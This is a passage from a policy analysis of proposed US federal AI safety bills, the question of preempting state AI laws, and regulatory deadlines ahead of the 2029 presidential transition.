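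| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Set weak standards |

The last column is an inference from the powers each bill would create. The president can fire the Commerce secretary, so all three bills depend on who wins in 2028. Third-party lawsuits under the SAFE AI Act would depend less on the election, because the people harmed could bring them under any president.

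The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, letting the renamed safety institute limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. The sponsors announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

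The FRONTIER Act has lost Republican support as it has changed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the version introduced in July had three sponsors from each party. Representative Jay Obernolte, its lead Republican, has not formally joined Trahan's revision, though she says they are still talking. Losing Republican support matters for how long the law would last as well as whether it passes, because support from both parties probably protects a policy after an election. The SAFE AI Act has a small advantage here because it has one Republican supporter.

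Any of these bills that has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Federal law and the states

The sponsors of federal AI bills have moved away from overriding state laws. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden them for three years and put existing federal programs into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one sponsor, the Democrat Scott Peters, welcomed uniform standards in place of a patchwork of state rules. A Senate draft in September combined an override with new duties for AI companies (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three bills from the end of the year would override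 stronger state laws.

In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the Computer & Communications Industry Association as leading the industry's continuing campaign for a single national standard after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut. Congress was then considering a federal minimum that states could exceed. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has contested every federal attempt to do so since Trump's order of December 2025.

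Companies should plan for state AI laws to stay in force at least until 2029. With Democrats in control of Congress, a federal override of those laws would probably need to include federal duties strong enough to win Democratic votes, so it would be unlikely to reduce companies' obligations much.

### Deadlines before January 2029

The next president takes office on January 20, 2029. Anyone who wants a policy in place before a possible change of party can work back from that date to find deadlines.

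| Date | What would have to happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 20, 2027 | A statute with an 18-month delay becomes law | It would take full effect before the inauguration |
| November 2027 | An agency publishes a final rule | The median challenge takes about 14 months to reach a D.C. Circuit decision |
| Early June 2028 | A final rule reaches both chambers of Congress | The lookback window opened on June 13 in 2016, though not until August in 2020 and 2024 |
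| November 21, 2028 | An agency publishes a major rule | Major rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication |

A proposed rule usually takes at least a year to become final, so an agency that hasn't proposed one has little chance of meeting the November 2027 date. Export controls are an exception, because they need no public comment. Missing the first date would also leave the next administration to put most of the SAFE AI Act into effect, including the rules the Act needs to work.

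These dates matter much less if a Republican wins in 2028. If a Democrat wins, the new administration may want more regulation of AI. In a poll that the newsletter Transformer published in early December, voters said they want the next president to support slowing AI down. A company that expects a change of party to end its federal duties could be badly wrong.
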